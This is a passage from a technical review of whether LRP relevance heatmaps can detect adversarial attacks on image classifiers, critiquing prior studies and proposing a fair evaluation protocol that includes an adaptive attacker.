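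A larger change in a map doesn't necessarily reflect the new decision. In Wagner's main example, a picture of a cat, the alpha 2 map contains a relevance of about 3 × 10²¹. Alpha 2 can at most triple the absolute total at each of the network's 13 convolutional, batch normalisation and dense layers, which would multiply it by only about 1.6 million. A value of 10²¹ therefore suggests a numerical fault or an implementation that doesn't conserve relevance. Wagner also excluded 291 attacked and 31 original images because their epsilon maps contained undefined values. The low rank correlations for these two settings may partly reflect instability, which could have been revealed by mapping images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation.

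Wagner also set all negative relevance to zero before computing the measures, which can hide differences between rules. In the two-output example network, the attack changes the LRP-0 map of the predicted class from (14.3, 12.0, −20) to (12.48, 13.78, −20). Without the negative values, pixel 1's share goes from 54% to 48% and pixel 2's from 46% to 52%. The z-plus rule gives almost identical shares, so on this measure the two rules would appear to react to the attack in the same way.

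These results deserve less weight than those of a peer-reviewed paper that tests several networks. The thesis covers one small network and one kind of attack, and its text misquotes several medians from its own tables. The figures above come from the tables. The thesis also reuses Dieter and Zisgen's network and images, so it isn't an independent replication of their result. Its main value is that it changes the rule while keeping the network and images fixed.

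### Whether the map adds anything to the logits

If the rule conserves relevance, the values in an unscaled map add up to the logit being explained, so a detector given these maps could recognise attacks by their unusual logits without using the positions of the relevance. Testing whether the map provides more information than the logits requires comparing attacked images with unaltered ones that have the same logits.

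In the example network, the attacked input (1.04, 1.06, 1.0) and an ordinary input (1.44, 1.46, 1.5) give exactly the same scores, 6.24 and 6.26. The z-plus map for class B is (2.97, 3.29, 0) for the attacked input and (2.98, 3.28, 0) for the ordinary one, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The LRP-0 maps do differ, at (12.48, 13.78, −20) and (17.28, 18.98, −30), but only because the ordinary input has larger pixel values. A detector trained on such pairs might learn to recognise brightness instead of attacks. An attack could leave traces in far more places in a real network, but the comparison would work the same way.

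Two detectors use attribution methods that don't pass relevance backwards through the network, which suggests that any such trace isn't specific to LRP. The first, by Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, uses SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, and takes its "signatures" from the penultimate layer. Klawikowska and colleagues adapted their two-dimensional plots from this detector, but used LRP on the last layer. The second, *ML-LOO*, removes one feature at a time, records how the output changes, and flags images for which these changes are unusually spread out.

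Simpler signals, such as the hidden activations that Ben Hmida and Khan's detector uses, may detect attacks as well as relevance maps do. A fair comparison would train the same kind of detector on the logits, on their variation under noise, and on the hidden activations, then add the relevance map to each. The map helps detection only if adding it raises the share of attacks caught without raising the share of clean images flagged.

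Even a heatmap that adds nothing to detection might show where an image has changed, which the logits can't do. Testing this requires attacks whose location is known, so *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) confines the perturbation to one region. It argues that human judgement is a poor standard for explanations, since adversarial examples show how differently people and networks can reason. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility* (2023) also perturbs chosen regions, in images and audio, and finds that explanation methods often fail to identify them.

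For LRP, such a test should place the altered region away from the main object, so that a map can't pass just by highlighting the object. If the region covers 5% of the image, the test should compare its share of the relevance with the 5% that a uniform map would give it, and with its share in the clean image's map. Restoring the region's original pixels should bring back the original label. That is trivially true if the attack changed nothing else, but replacing the altered pixels with pixels from other photographs would show whether the new label depends on the attack's exact pattern.

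### Attackers who know about the map

A detector can pass all these tests and still fail once attackers learn how it works. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detection methods and bypassed all of them. They considered attackers with no, partial and full knowledge of the detector, and wrote new loss functions for attacks that had to evade a detector as well as fool the classifier. Properties that had seemed inherent in adversarial examples turned out to be specific to particular attacks. None of the ten detectors used LRP, so the result suggests that detectors based on relevance maps could also fail, but doesn't prove it.

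Few of the LRP studies included an attacker of this kind. Klawikowska and colleagues and Raulf and colleagues did not, and the adaptive attack that Brama and Grinshpoun tested didn't try to change the map. Brama and Grinshpoun left open whether attackers could manipulate an LRP map, since the earlier attacks they cite targeted gradient-based methods. Dombrowski and colleagues had already manipulated z-plus LRP maps by then, but neither they nor Brama and Grinshpoun tested an attacker who changes the label and controls the map at the same time.

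LRP can also help the attacker. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* uses relevance to guide an attack on systems that choose a broad category and then a specific class. An attacker who can compute the defender's heatmap knows which pixels the defender is likely to inspect.

Using two explanation methods might make the attack harder. Brama and Grinshpoun cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which perturbations designed to mislead one method seldom misled another. But that work didn't include LRP, and an attacker who knows about both methods can target both. Two closely related methods, such as LRP-0 and gradient times input, would offer little protection.

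### A test that could settle the dispute

Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by attacking a set of images once and testing every LRP rule on the same saved results. The set should include one-pixel, localised and diffuse attacks, some targeted and some untargeted, against at least one convolutional network and one vision transformer. The rules should include LRP-0, z-plus, a composite and a contrastive method. Researchers should release each heatmap in raw form, with the signs and total of its relevance scores intact, and record how the software handles biases and batch normalisation.

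For every attacked image, researchers should compute four maps, explaining the original class and the new class on both the clean and the attacked image. In the two-output example network, researchers who explained only the predicted class would see pixel 1's relevance under z-plus drop by 0.47. If the pixels are changed first and the class second, the pixels account for 0.23 of this drop and the class for 0.24. In the opposite order, the class accounts for 0.30 and the pixels for 0.17. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.27 to the class and 0.20 to the pixels, so more than half of the attack's apparent effect comes from explaining a different class.

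Further comparisons would separate the other possible causes of a changed map:

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Attacked images and images with random noise of the same size | Whether the map reacts to any small change |
| Successful and failed attacks | Whether the map follows the change of label |
| Attacked images and ordinary misclassified photographs | Whether the map reveals attacks or mistakes in general |
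| Attacked images and clean ones with similar logits | Whether the map adds anything to the scores |

The claim that people can see an attack in a heatmap needs a separate experiment. Participants would see one map at a time, without the original for comparison, and judge whether someone had altered the image. Half of the maps could come from clean images, including some where the network relies on a caption or the bars of a cage. If participants did no better than chance, reversed colours or a shifted focus would reveal an attack only to someone who has the clean image.

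A fair test sets an automatic detector's threshold on one set of clean images and measures its false-alarm rate on another. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 300 clean images would produce about three false alarms on average, but a single test could easily produce none or six. With 10,000 clean images, the expected number is 100, give or take about 20, which is precise enough to compare detectors.

The last stage is an attacker who knows the rule, the class explained and the threshold. To give the network's label t while keeping the map close to a harmless-looking one, R*, the attacker could search for the perturbation δ that minimises

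J(x + δ, t) + λ · ‖R(x + δ) − R*‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss J is small when the network answers t, R(x + δ) is the map the defender would inspect, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the map. R* could be the clean image's own map or the map of an ordinary image of class t. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, the second term depends on derivatives of the gradient, which are zero almost everywhere. The attacker would therefore replace ReLU with softplus during the search, then check the result on the original ReLU network.

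The search should run for at least as long as Dombrowski and colleagues' 1,500 steps, from several starting points and with several values of λ. The researchers would then compare the smallest ε that changes the label with the smallest ε that also gets past inspection of the map. If the first is 2/255 and the second 2.5/255, the attacker has to change pixels by at most half a brightness level more to get past the inspection. If the second is 16/255, the attacker needs a change eight times as large, which a person might notice without any map.
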